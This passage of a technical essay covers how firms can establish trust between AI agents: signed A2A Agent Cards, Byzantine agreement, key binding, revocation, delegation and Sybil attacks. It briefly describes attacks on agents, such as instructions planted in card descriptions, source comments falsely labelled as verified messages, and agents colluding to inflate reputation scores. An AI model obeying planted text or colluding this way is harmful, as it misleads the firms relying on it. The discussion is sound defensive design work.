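The firms could fix both problems by having each harness sign every message it sends. The coordinator would forward the signed original with its own signed sequence number, and the receiving harness would repeat the six checks. Agreeing on a canonical form should not be difficult, since Qian and colleagues' two implementations already produce byte-identical messages after normalisation.

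### Signed Agent Cards in A2A

The Agent-to-Agent protocol does specify signatures, but for a different purpose. An *Agent Card* is a JSON file that describes an agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the login methods it supports. Other agents read the card before sending it work. The card's signature field first appeared in version 0.3, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Version 1.0, which the Agentic AI Foundation dates to March 2026, settled how to produce and check a signature.

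Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the signature covers the whole card except the signature field. The publisher removes certain unset or default fields, puts the rest in RFC 8785 form and signs the result. Signing is optional, and clients are advised but not required to verify at least one signature before they trust a card. A client that does verify must follow the listed steps and must not use expired or revoked keys.

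A card signature covers only the card, not the tasks and messages that follow. If Firm A verifies Firm B's card, it has evidence of where to send a request, but no proof of what Firm B's agent later replies.

The specification lets the client choose how to find the key. The signature's header contains a key ID and may also contain a web address where the client can download the key. If Firm A's harness accepts any address in the header, an attacker can replace the card, sign the replacement and supply the address of their own key. The replacement's signature will then pass verification. Firm A can prevent this by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which the specification permits.

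A verified signature also doesn't prove that a card is current. The specification's list of header fields includes no date, so an attacker could serve an old card with a valid signature that points to an address Firm B has since given up. Firm A's harness could reduce this risk by recording the newest card version it has seen.

Differences in canonical form can make verification fail even without an attacker. Under the detailed rules, a setting such as `"streaming": false` stays in the signed text if the publisher set it explicitly, but the shorter verification steps tell clients to remove properties with default values. A client that followed those steps literally would compute different bytes and reject a genuine card. This error doesn't let forged cards through, but developers may be tempted to turn off a check that keeps rejecting genuine ones.

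Developers also have to turn verification on. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing a published card and verifying a received one are separate options, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Clients can therefore leave signatures unchecked even when the publisher signs every card. Ghumare notes that the A2A libraries supply the functions but developers must connect them, and ranks verification by the client above every other security task.

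According to its documentation, *A2A agent card*, Lumar's auditing tool treats unsigned cards as acceptable but flags cards whose signing key comes from the worked examples in published standards. The private halves of those keys are public, so anyone can use them to produce a valid signature. Lumar adds that no specification requires checking for these keys.

It is unclear how many deployed agents sign their cards or how many clients verify them. AgentLair (2026), an agent-monitoring vendor, lists a card signature among five additions that any agent could adopt. Signing and verification are optional in both the specification and AG2, so low adoption is plausible.

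Ghumare describes two attacks that show what a card signature can and can't prevent. In *shadowing*, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. A client that knows which key to expect will reject the copy. In *context poisoning*, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. If the publisher wrote those instructions, the signature is valid and the attack still works.

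A signed card also does not show which program is answering at the address. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) therefore combines SPIRE, which identifies the running program, with Sigstore, which shows that a trusted process published the card. An attacker would then have to compromise both the running program's identity and the process that builds and publishes the software.

### What signatures change for agreement

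Signatures can also let a group tolerate more faulty machines. With signed orders, the three generals in Lamport and colleagues' example can agree even if one is a traitor. If a loyal commander orders an attack, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 cannot forge the commander's signature on an order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 attacks. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see that the commander lied, and both follow a rule they agreed on in advance, such as retreating.

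Larger groups need protection against a late surprise. A traitor could withhold the second order and show it to one lieutenant at the last moment, when he has no time to pass it on. Dolev and Strong's protocol, from 1983, prevents this by requiring more signatures as time goes on. With at most f faulty processes, it runs for f + 1 rounds:

1. In round 1, the sender signs a value and sends it to everyone.
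2. In round r, a process accepts a value only if it carries signatures from r different processes, including the sender.
3. A process that accepts a new value adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone in the next round.
4. After round f + 1, a process that has accepted exactly one value outputs it. Any other process outputs an agreed default.

An honest process that accepts a value before the last round can still pass it on. A value that arrives in the last round carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one honest process has already signed it and sent it to everyone. All honest processes therefore accept the same values and produce the same output.

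For example, when f = 1, there are two rounds. If a dishonest coordinator waits until round 2 to show Firm B a second version of edit 41, Firm B rejects that version because it carries only the coordinator's signature and round 2 requires two signatures.

The argument assumes that every message arrives within its round. Under partial synchrony, the replicas don't know how long to wait, and signatures no longer remove the n > 3f requirement. In the earlier example with three replicas, a Byzantine Q approves Firm A's bug fix with P and Firm B's refactoring with R. Signed approvals don't prevent this if the network delays all messages between P and R, because each must proceed without the other in case it has crashed.

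Both of Q's signatures are genuine. Once the delayed messages arrive, P and R can prove that Q cheated, but by then the repository has two histories. The same argument works for any n ≤ 3f if P, Q and R each stand for a group of at most f replicas.

Trusted hardware can stop Q from making the two statements. Each replica contains a small protected component with its own key and counter. The component attaches the next counter value to every message it signs and never reuses a value. Recipients process each replica's messages in counter order without skipping any. If Q's approval for P has number 7 and its approval for R has number 8, R must obtain message 7 before it can act on message 8, and therefore sees the approval that Q gave to P.

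With this hardware, a faulty replica that belongs to two quorums cannot secretly approve conflicting edits. Two quorums then need to share only one member, as with crashes, so the condition returns to n − 2f ≥ 1 and the smallest group is 2f + 1. Three firms with one replica each could tolerate one dishonest firm, whereas PBFT needs four firms. MinBFT, a 2013 protocol, uses counters this way.

The hardware must be combined with signatures that recipients can pass on, because preventing equivocation does not by itself lower the number of replicas needed in an asynchronous network, as Clement, Junqueira, Kate and Rodrigues proved in 2012. In the example, R must be able to verify message 7 even if P forwards it.

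The smaller group also depends on the hardware's integrity. If Firm B can extract the key or reset the counter, its replica can equivocate again, and three replicas are too few. A working counter doesn't prevent false content, because the component numbers and signs a wrong hash like any other.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The signature on Firm B's commit shows that someone used Firm B's key. The commit may still contain a false hash. Firm B's managers may not have wanted the edit, or a planted comment may have misled the model. Shahid and colleagues say CHAP cannot defend against similar cases, such as a person who approves a document without reading it or an agent that invents a citation.

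Fernandez's paper acknowledges this limit for signatures by people. It introduces the *Accountability Proof Block*, which records a human decision about an agent that the system has halted. The system supplies evidence, including the time, a unique ID, the cause of the halt and a hash of the agent's activity. A named person then lets the agent resume, refuses to let it resume, or recalibrates the system, and gives a reason. The person's signature covers both the evidence and the decision.

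Fernandez tried to alter, forge, reassign or replay signed records 1,800 times, and the verifier detected every attempt. The result mainly shows that the software works as designed. Fernandez notes that the security proofs rest on known properties of the signature scheme and the canonical form.

A person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, and Fernandez states that it will verify like any other. The record ties the decision to that person's key and shows that no system without the key fabricated it. If someone steals the key, the thief's decisions will be attributed to the owner, a case Fernandez treats as out of scope.

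In one of the experiments, the system halted 3,812 times, and 1,800 of these halts ended with a signed record. A threshold rule in the software chose the outcome each time, yet the records verified as decisions by a person called Alice. This is a sensible way to test the software, but a verifier that checks only the signature could not distinguish these records from decisions that Alice had considered.

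Alice could also be honest but misinformed. She signs the evidence the system gives her, and much of it is hashes that no person can read. A compromised system could show her false evidence and get a genuine signature on it.

The signature also doesn't stop Alice from contradicting herself. She could sign both a permission to resume and a refusal for the same halt. A single verifier would reject the second record because it has the same ID as the first. Two verifiers with separate lists of used IDs would each accept one, so Alice would have equivocated with valid signatures.

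Fernandez's partial answer is *k-of-n signing*. A decision counts only if at least k of the n registered people sign the same evidence and the same decision, so a thief would need k keys. In Fernandez's tests, the verifier rejected every record with too few signatures, a forged second signature, or one person's signature counted twice.

If up to f signers in a k-of-n rule may be dishonest, k must be greater than f so that they cannot approve something alone. If up to f may be unavailable, k can be at most n − f. Together these conditions require n ≥ 2f + 1, so a 2-of-3 rule seems to be enough for f = 1.

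A 2-of-3 rule still allows contradictory decisions. If Alice is dishonest, she can sign a permission with Bob and a refusal with Carol, and each decision then has two signatures. Preventing this requires the groups of signers to overlap as much as Byzantine quorums do, for example with a 3-of-4 rule.

The rule also doesn't require signers from different firms, so if two of the three signers work for Firm B, Firm B can approve a release alone. The two firms would do better to require at least one signature from each. Even then, both signers may approve a bad edit for the same reason, especially if they rely on summaries from the same model.

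### When a model rewrites a signed message

Suppose Firm B's agent signs this message: "The refactoring passed every test I ran, but I did not test password reset." Firm C's agent reads it and tells Firm A: "Firm B confirms that the refactoring passed its tests." Firm C's harness signs the new message, and Firm A's harness verifies the signature. This proves that Firm C's key signed the summary, but not that Firm B said what the summary attributes to it, because Firm B's signature covers only the bytes of its original message.

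Firm B's signature also doesn't cover a faithful paraphrase, since changing even one word produces a message that Firm B never signed. The signed text can also be lost inside a single agent, when the harness replaces old messages with a summary. The model may later treat a sentence from the summary as Firm B's own statement.

Labels in the text do not solve this. If the harness writes "signature verified" above a message, the model is relying on the label without checking anything itself, and anyone who can put text in front of the model can write the same words. An attacker could begin a comment in a source file with "Verified message from Firm A's security team", and the model could not reliably recognise the fake.

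A model with a code tool could run a real signature check, but it would still choose which key and message to give the tool, and a planted instruction could influence both choices.

The harness therefore has to verify messages and keep track of where their content came from. One way to do this is as follows:

1. The harness verifies each message before the model reads it, and stores the signed original under a reference number.
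2. It gives the model the text and the reference number, but keeps the result of the verification in its own records.
3. When the model relies on a message, it cites the number. The harness confirms that the number exists and attaches the signed original to the outgoing message.
4. When the model wants to quote a message, the harness copies the words from the original.
5. Before any action that requires approval, the harness looks for a signed approval in its own records.

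The last step matters most because it works even when a fake label has fooled the model. If a planted comment convinces Firm B's model that Firm A has approved a release, the harness still finds no approval signed by Firm A and does not proceed.

If Firm B's message contains confidential material, Firm C may be free to tell Firm A that the tests passed but not to forward the whole message. Firm C could send a hash of the original instead, and Firm A could later ask Firm B to produce the matching text. Until Firm B does, Firm A would be relying on Firm C's version.

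When a person edits an agent's draft, CHAP records a hash of the draft, the exact changes and the final text. An optional flag indicates whether the edit kept the original intent, but CHAP does not check that it is accurate. The list of changes would be of little use for a summary, because nearly every word is new. To test Firm C's claim that it had preserved the meaning, Firm A would have to read what Firm B had signed.

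## Binding keys to organisations that share no authority

A valid signature on a commit shows that someone used a particular key. To hold Firm B responsible for the commit, Firm A also has to connect the key to Firm B and establish that Firm B allowed this agent to make this change. Inside one company, an administrator can look up both facts in the company's own accounts, but Firm A and Firm B have no common administrator.

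Qian and colleagues leave this problem to the firms that deploy MPAC. Even in the verified profile, where the coordinator can check each credential with its issuer, the two firms have to decide which issuers to accept and what those issuers must check.

### The links from a key to a commit

Trust binding has five links, and a different party may vouch for each one.

| Link | Who vouches | How it can fail |
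|---|---|---|
| Key to running agent | Whoever operates the machine | A thief copies the key, or an administrator runs a different program with it |
| Agent to organisation | The organisation's identity server | The server still lists an agent that the firm retired months ago |
| Organisation to legal entity | A certificate authority, a company register or the other firm's own staff | The name belongs to a shell company or to another firm with a similar name |
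| Agent to delegated authority | A person at the organisation who may grant it | That person had no right to grant it |
| Authority to this action | The owner of the resource, using the grant | The grant covers a different file, or someone withdrew it a minute ago |

Suppose Firm B's agent runs on a cloud provider's servers. Firm B has also hired a subcontractor, Firm E, whose own agent wrote part of the refactoring. Firm B's agent commits the result to Firm A's repository, and Firm A has to check the following:

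1. The signature verifies under the key on record. Firm A can calculate this itself.
2. The key is in the hands of the harness that Firm B deployed. Firm A takes Firm B's word for this, and Firm B takes the cloud provider's, because the provider's staff control the machines.
3. The agent acts for Firm B. Firm A relies on Firm B's identity server.
4. This "Firm B" is the company that signed the contract. Firm A relies on a certificate authority, a company register, or its own staff who negotiated with Firm B.
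5. Firm B allowed the agent to change the login code. Firm A relies on the manager who issued the grant, and on Firm B's assurance that the manager could issue it.
6. Firm E's agent had permission to contribute and kept within its limits. Firm A has only Firm B's word, unless Firm E's agent signed its part.
7. The grant is still in force and covers this commit. Firm A can compare the commit with the grant, but it depends on Firm B to report a withdrawal.

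Firm B could later disown the commit by claiming that the second or fifth check should have failed, so Firm A needs the evidence before it accepts the commit.

A contract can shorten the list of checks. If Firm B agrees to take responsibility for its cloud provider and subcontractors, Firm A can skip the second and sixth checks and hold Firm B responsible for anything signed with its key. This takes less work, but Firm A then cannot exclude a subcontractor it distrusts.

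### What the existing mechanisms vouch for

Software for building agents mostly doesn't help with these checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reviews frameworks such as AutoGen, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK and finds that none gives an agent an identity that another organisation can verify. The firms have to borrow mechanisms designed for websites, human users and ordinary programs.

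A certificate authority issues a basic web certificate after checking that the applicant controls a domain name. If Firm A already knows that Firm B owns firm-b.example, it can trust a key published there about as much as it trusts Firm B's website. But an attacker can get an equally valid certificate for firm-b-agents.example, and if Firm B lets its domain lapse, the next owner can get one for the original name. Some certificates include a company name that the authority has checked, but even these don't list which agents may commit code.

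SPIFFE is a workload identity standard, meaning that it names running programs. A server checks properties of a program and its machine, then issues a short-lived document containing a name such as spiffe://firm-b.example/refactoring-agent. Each operator names the programs in its own *trust domain*, and two operators can federate by exchanging their domains' public keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for tying agents to legal persons, points out that such a name identifies a process and has meaning only inside the operator's domain or one federated with it. Firm A would still need another source for Firm B's legal identity and the agent's permissions.

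*AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, adds that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. It also notes that a SPIFFE identity used for a tool call has no defined connection to the same agent's A2A card. The first objection seems weaker, because SPIFFE can also issue signed web tokens.

**OAuth across domains.** OAuth lets an application act with limited permissions on someone's behalf. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, extend it to two organisations that each run an authorisation server. For the two firms, it would work like this:

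1. Firm B's agent asks Firm B's server to exchange its current token for a grant addressed to Firm A's server.
2. Firm B's server checks the request, signs the grant and returns it.
3. The agent presents the grant to Firm A's server, which checks Firm B's signature and confirms that the grant names it as the recipient.
4. Firm A's server issues its own access token, which the agent uses at the repository.

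Firm A keeps the final say and doesn't have to create an account for each of Firm B's agents. But the two servers need an existing trust relationship, usually set up by exchanging public keys, so the method doesn't verify that the key Firm A received came from Firm B. The grant is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, single use, or a separate login by the agent. They also advise addressing each grant to one server so that the recipient can't present it elsewhere.

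In OpenID Federation, Firm A trusts a *trust anchor*, such as an industry association, which signs statements about its members' keys. Large federations can have intermediate bodies between the anchor and the members. Firm A follows the signed statements from Firm B up to the anchor, so the two firms don't need their own agreement about keys. This chain of statements identifies Firm B's servers, but somebody still has to decide what Firm B's individual agents may do at Firm A.

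A decentralised identifier is a name whose controller publishes the keys for it. A verifiable credential is a claim signed by an issuer, such as "this agent acts for Firm B". Firm A can check the signature without a central login service, but it still has to trust the issuer, because anyone can issue a credential about anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical components as mature but finds no widely trusted issuer for agents. It draws a comparison with Let's Encrypt, which made web certificates nearly universal by issuing them free and automatically.

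An agent registry lists agents so that others can find them. Its value as evidence depends on what the operator checks before adding an entry. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the Non-Human Identity Management Group recommends that every machine identity have an owner of record in an authoritative registry. Some registries also plan to publish reputation scores. According to Reid and colleagues, MIT's Project NANDA is building a federated registry with scores for accuracy and past incidents. The scores come from agents' reports about each other, so agents could collude to inflate them.

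### Standards, drafts and deployments in late 2026

Several of these mechanisms rest on finished standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued OAuth 2.0 in 2012 and its token exchange method in 2020. The OpenID Foundation has approved OpenID Federation 1.0 as a final specification. It has also approved version 1.1, after a vote that closed on 5 May 2026, according to the news list in its *OpenID Connect Ephemeral Subject Identifier 1.0 Final Specification Approved*. According to the blog self-issued, version 1.1 separates the general rules for establishing trust from the parts specific to OpenID Connect and OAuth, which should make those rules easier to use with an agent protocol.

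Work aimed at agents is less advanced than Schwenkschuster and colleagues' draft, which in October 2026 was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as an IETF standard. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group on workload identity adopted the document and replaced it with the group's own draft in September. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change or fail.

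*AIP* examined four IETF drafts on agent identity from early 2026. One binds an agent's identity to its owner's in a single credential, which would strengthen the link from agent to organisation, but it covers only two parties at a time. *AIP* found no draft that combined delegation, use across several protocols, and tracking of where results came from.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* counts more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, was still asking for comments in November on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence",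 instead of "AI".) The centre has released a summary of the responses but has yet to draft a project description. In a post based on the comments, NIST argues that many of the weaknesses are old identity-management problems and that existing standards are a good place to start.

Version 1.0 of A2A is finished, but because clients choose which keys to trust, it leaves the link from key to organisation to them.

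Most deployments solve an easier problem than Firm A's. *AIP* lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as production users of SPIFFE, and describes SPIFFE as strongest for stable programs inside one infrastructure. Implementers from nine countries tested OpenID Federation together in Amsterdam in February 2026. The developers' site *OpenID Federation in the wild* lists Italy's national digital identity system as a user, but that system identifies people who log in to services, not agents that edit shared files.

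Payments come closer. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Cardholders can authorise an agent to buy something, and the merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. The banks and merchants already share the card network's contracts and rulebook, whereas Firm A and Firm B would have to create their own.

### Choosing a common trust anchor

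Two firms can exchange keys directly. Their lawyers meet, confirm each other's company details, and each hand over the public key of their firm's authorisation server. This is probably the best method for Firm A and Firm B, but it scales badly. Connecting every pair among n firms takes n(n − 1)/2 exchanges, so 20 firms would need 190. With a common anchor, they would need only 20 memberships.

The anchor then has some of the powers of a dishonest coordinator. It could falsely state that an attacker's key belongs to Firm B, or give Firm A one key for Firm B and Firm C another. If Firm A runs the anchor, Firm B again depends on Firm A in any dispute. An industry association is more neutral, but its staff may check little more than whether a member has paid its fee.

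The firms could require statements from two anchors, such as the association and a company register, so that an attacker would have to deceive both. However, no new member can join while either is offline. Firm A can also record Firm B's key after the first meeting and question any unexpected replacement. An honest Firm B that loses its key would then have to repeat the lawyers' meeting.

Reid and colleagues argue that no party on the open internet has both the standing and the funding to become the common issuer. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed, but say that none has taken this on. Agents from different vendors may also use incompatible identity systems, so even an anchor that everybody trusts could fail to work for all of them.

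### Revoking a key while work is in progress

Suppose Firm B discovers at 10:00 that someone has stolen its agent's key. It disables the agent on its own server, but Firm A's server may already have issued an access token.

In the worked example by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, both the grant and the access token last 60 seconds. An agent that received a grant just before 10:00 could redeem it almost 60 seconds later and then use the access token for another 60. If G is the lifetime of the grant and T that of the access token, access can continue for up to

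G + T

after Firm B disables the agent, or about two minutes here. This assumes that Firm A's server does not issue a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens. With one, the thief could keep working after Firm B had ended the session, and the draft advises against issuing refresh tokens across domains for this reason.

Short lifetimes make an agent depend on frequent renewal. An agent that works for eight hours with 60-second tokens needs 480 of them. A harness can renew them automatically, but if Firm B's server goes down, the agent has to stop within two minutes. Reid and colleagues consider short-lived credentials a poor fit for long-running agents.

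Firm B could also send Firm A a warning. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports the approval of three final specifications for such warnings, covering the delivery of security events, changes to a session and changes to an account's security. A warning can arrive in a second, but if the network loses it, Firm A cannot tell whether a warning was lost or there was no problem. The firms therefore need both warnings and expiry dates.

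Authority can also change between the time it is checked and the time it is used. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent that negotiates for several days. Its owner mistakenly authorises $20,000, then notices and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. In MPAC's pre-commit model, Firm A's coordinator might likewise approve an edit at 9:58 and accept the commit at 10:03 without checking whether the agent still had permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking a versioned record of the organisation's authority, and how recent that record is, every time someone relies on it.

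A second check still leaves a gap before the commit, though a smaller one. The coordinator can close it by putting revocations in the same sequence as commits. If the revocation is number 42, commit 41 stands and the coordinator rejects commit 43. Firm B needs a signed receipt for its revocation, since a coordinator run by Firm A could otherwise claim the revocation arrived later.

Commit 41 may still be the thief's work. If the theft happened at 9:00, somebody has to review every commit the agent made in the following hour. If agents can change the repository only through commits, Firm A can simply discard unfinished edits and reassign the task.

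Revoking one agent can also affect others. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes invalidating every credential derived from the revoked one and recording how long the agents took to stop. Firm A can use that interval to identify which commits to review. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that treats delegation as a graph and revokes individual connections. If two of Firm B's agents use the same testing agent and Firm B revokes one of those two, the testing agent keeps its access through the other.

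### Permissions with different meanings

Suppose Firm B's server issues a grant with the permission "login: write". At Firm B, this permission lets an agent propose changes for a person to review, but at Firm A it lets an agent change the version customers use. Firm B's agent therefore gains a power at Firm A that nobody at Firm B intended to request, even though every signature is valid.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues allow either server to translate, add or remove details as a grant crosses the boundary. In one example, a bank sends a payment company a customer's transaction limit but removes the type of account. The draft doesn't define how to represent the translated details, and requires the two sides to agree on what they mean, such as whether a limit of $10,000 applies to each payment or to a whole day.

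A finished standard covers part of this problem. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) announces a common way for an application to check with a policy service whether a request is allowed. Firm A could use it to check with its own policy service whether an agent may write to a particular file, but the standard does not define what "write" means at Firm A.

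For a small project, the firms could write down ten or twenty concrete actions, such as "open a change for review" and "merge a change into the release". They could then run the same sample requests through both servers and compare the answers. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary, joint tests, and a structured acknowledgement of the terms from both agents before a transaction. They also note that a common message format still allows different interpretations of its fields. The harnesses should apply the agreed definitions in ordinary code, because two language models could agree on a sentence and still interpret it differently.

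### Delegation through several agents

Suppose Firm A lets Firm B's agent edit up to 20 files in the login folder until Friday. The agent passes part of the job to Firm E's agent, with permission to edit up to five of those files until Wednesday. A safe chain only ever narrows the permission. If Sₖ is the set of actions allowed after k steps, the rule is

Sₖ ⊆ Sₖ₋₁ at every step,

and no later credential may outlive an earlier one. Firm A can check this if it receives every credential in the chain. Some designs let the holder of a credential create a narrower one without asking the issuer, which is convenient when agents start and stop quickly. But the issuer may then have no list of the derived credentials when it wants to revoke them.

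Narrowing each credential does not limit the total. If Firm B's agent may edit 20 files, it could give two sub-agents permission to edit 20 each, and together they could edit 40. *Provable Authority* addresses this by reserving part of the total before it issues a single-use credential. If the first sub-agent reserves 15 of the 20 files, a request for ten more fails. This requires one shared counter, or several copies of it kept in agreement, because two independent copies could each approve the last five files.

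A chain can also contain an agent that nobody can verify. For example, Firm E's agent might use an anonymous tool that calls another agent, whose signature is valid. Firm A could then verify the last agent's key but not that its instructions came from Firm B. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal argument that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

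Firm B can restore accountability by treating the result as an untrusted suggestion. Its own agent would review the code and commit it under Firm B's authority. Firm A would then know who is responsible for the commit, though not who wrote each line.

The IETF draft *Transaction Tokens* describes a way to keep the identities of the user and the programs attached to a request as it moves between programs. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* describes it as working within a single trusted domain. Firm B could use it to track its own agents, but would need another mechanism to carry the record to Firm A. Firm B may also not want Firm A to see all of its suppliers. Removing the suppliers' names from the record protects Firm B's business information but leaves Firm A with less to check.

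### A new model behind the same key

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* emphasises that an agent's behaviour depends on the model and system prompt it is currently using. Suppose Firm A tests Firm B's agent on Friday, and on Monday Firm B switches to a cheaper model. The key still belongs to Firm B's agent, and the agent still acts for Firm B with the same permissions. All five links hold, but Firm A's test results no longer describe the agent.

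The firms can tie the key to a signed list of the agent's components, including the harness version, the model's name, a hash of the system prompt and the available tools. If any of these changes, Firm B has to publish a new list, and Firm A can repeat its tests before accepting more commits. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes rechecking an agent at set events and recording every failed check.

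Firm B may be unable to verify its own list. If it rents its model, it only exchanges text with a named service, and the provider could replace the model without changing the name. Attested hardware at Firm B would confirm only that the harness is the same. The provider would have to attest to the model it ran, which would add another party for Firm A to trust.

A hash of the prompt shows that the prompt changed but not whether the change matters. An agent's behaviour also depends on the files and notes it reads, which can change with every call. The list is therefore useful for deciding when to test an agent again, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as it did in the last test.

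### When a valid key has done harm

Suppose Firm B's agent commits code that exposes customer accounts. The key was valid and the grant covered the edit. Firm B might blame a thief, its cloud provider, Firm E or a comment planted in Firm A's code. Firm A can tell from the signature which organisation to pursue, but not who was at fault.

A contract could, by default, hold Firm B responsible for everything its key signs until Firm A's coordinator acknowledges a revocation, and have Firm A bear the loss from any commit it accepts afterwards. Liability for a bank card often shifts in a similar way once the customer reports the card missing. Firm B could recover any money it pays from its cloud provider or from Firm E under separate contracts. The firms should also decide what happens if Firm A's own employee planted the misleading comment, since the default would make Firm B pay for it.

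*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes attaching each running agent to a registered legal object and an identified legal person, so that an injured party would know whom to approach. Reid and colleagues suggest naming an arbitrator in advance, agreeing what counts as evidence, and allowing a period in which a firm can cancel an important transaction. A cancellation period works for a server order but does little for a leaked password.

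Reid and colleagues' framework also covers the evidence. The Gradient Institute prepared it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources and published it in August 2026. It distinguishes systems governed by one organisation, systems governed by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. Firm A and Firm B belong in the second group.

In that group, an investigation can fail because each firm has its own records and nobody can join them. The framework calls for three things:

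- a shared identity system that links every agent to a principal other participants can check
- a shared log that participants can trust because any alteration would show
- signed records from each participant of what its own agents did in its own systems.

After the flawed commit, Firm E's record would cover the code it delivered, Firm B's would cover the review and the commit, and Firm A's would cover the decision to accept it. Common identifiers would let an investigator put these in order. If Firm B's record lists a security test as passed and Firm E's lists the same test as never run, the investigator would know to examine that discrepancy.

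A participant's signature commits it to the accuracy of its record but, as Reid and colleagues add, "does not prove the action happened". Firms B and E could still sign the same false account of a test. The signatures help when a firm later changes its account or when another record contradicts it.

The framework also does not cover cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Its recommendations therefore suit honest firms whose agents make mistakes or come under attack. If Firm B itself may be dishonest, Firm A must also return to the Byzantine model and decide how many votes Firm B can control.

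### Counting owners instead of keys

The n > 3f bound applies to identities, and one owner may have many. Creating false identities to gain influence is called a *Sybil attack*. Suppose Firms A, B, C and D run one replica each and allow anyone with a valid key to join. Firm B registers three more replicas under invented company names. The other firms believe the group now has seven independent members, so they set f = 2 and require five approvals.

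Firm B has four votes, so it can approve the bug fix with Firm A and the refactoring with Firm C, giving each edit five approvals under the same number. The repository then has two histories, even though three of the four firms are honest. Verifying signatures does not prevent this, because each of Firm B's keys is genuine.

The designer has to count by owner. Let wᵢ be the number of replicas that owner i controls, and suppose that up to F owners may be dishonest. The worst case is that the F largest owners are the dishonest ones, so the condition becomes

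n > 3 × (the sum of the F largest wᵢ).

If the system must tolerate one faulty owner (F = 1), every owner must have less than a third of the replicas. Four firms with two replicas each meet this condition, since each has two of eight. If one firm adds another replica, the condition fails because that firm then has exactly a third, three of nine. The group can also give each owner one vote, however many replicas it runs.

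Limits on individual agents have the same weakness. If each agent may claim five files in an MPAC session, Firm B can claim 50 by registering ten agents. A limit for each principal prevents this, as long as the coordinator knows which agents belong to Firm B.

A determined owner can also attack the link between an agent and a legal entity. One firm could form three companies with different directors and get a genuine credential for each, and a register would correctly list them as separate legal entities. To detect this, the group would need to know who controls the companies, which is harder to check and may change after they join. The group can make the attack harder by requiring a deposit, a trading history or an introduction from an existing member, but these rules also keep out honest newcomers.

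Open platforms make false identities much easier to create. Reid and colleagues cite a security investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, which could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. A reputation system that counted each agent as an independent reviewer would be easy to manipulate, though running many agents is not itself an attack. Reid and colleagues recommend binding each agent to a principal, limiting each person to one root credential, and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike.

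Different owners can also share a supplier. If Firms B, C and D all rent machines from one cloud provider, an intruder at that provider could control three of the four replicas. The designer should therefore also check that no single party, including hosts and software suppliers, could take over more than f replicas.

A shared model provider is a different kind of risk, one that affects a panel of agents that judges edits but not replicas that run only ordinary code. Suppose seven of the nine honest agents on the earlier panel of ten use the same provider's model. After a faulty update, all seven might approve the same bad edit, and that panel already had no safe threshold when six honest agents made the same mistake.

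If the provider goes offline, seven votes are missing. If the Byzantine agent is also silent, only two votes remain, which is below any safe threshold. If the models can also use their agents' signing keys, a compromised provider could make all seven agents equivocate, so the designer would have to count them as Byzantine.

Firms with a contract can require each other to disclose their model providers and to announce any change. Reid and colleagues warn that nobody can verify how many agents depend on the same model in an open environment.
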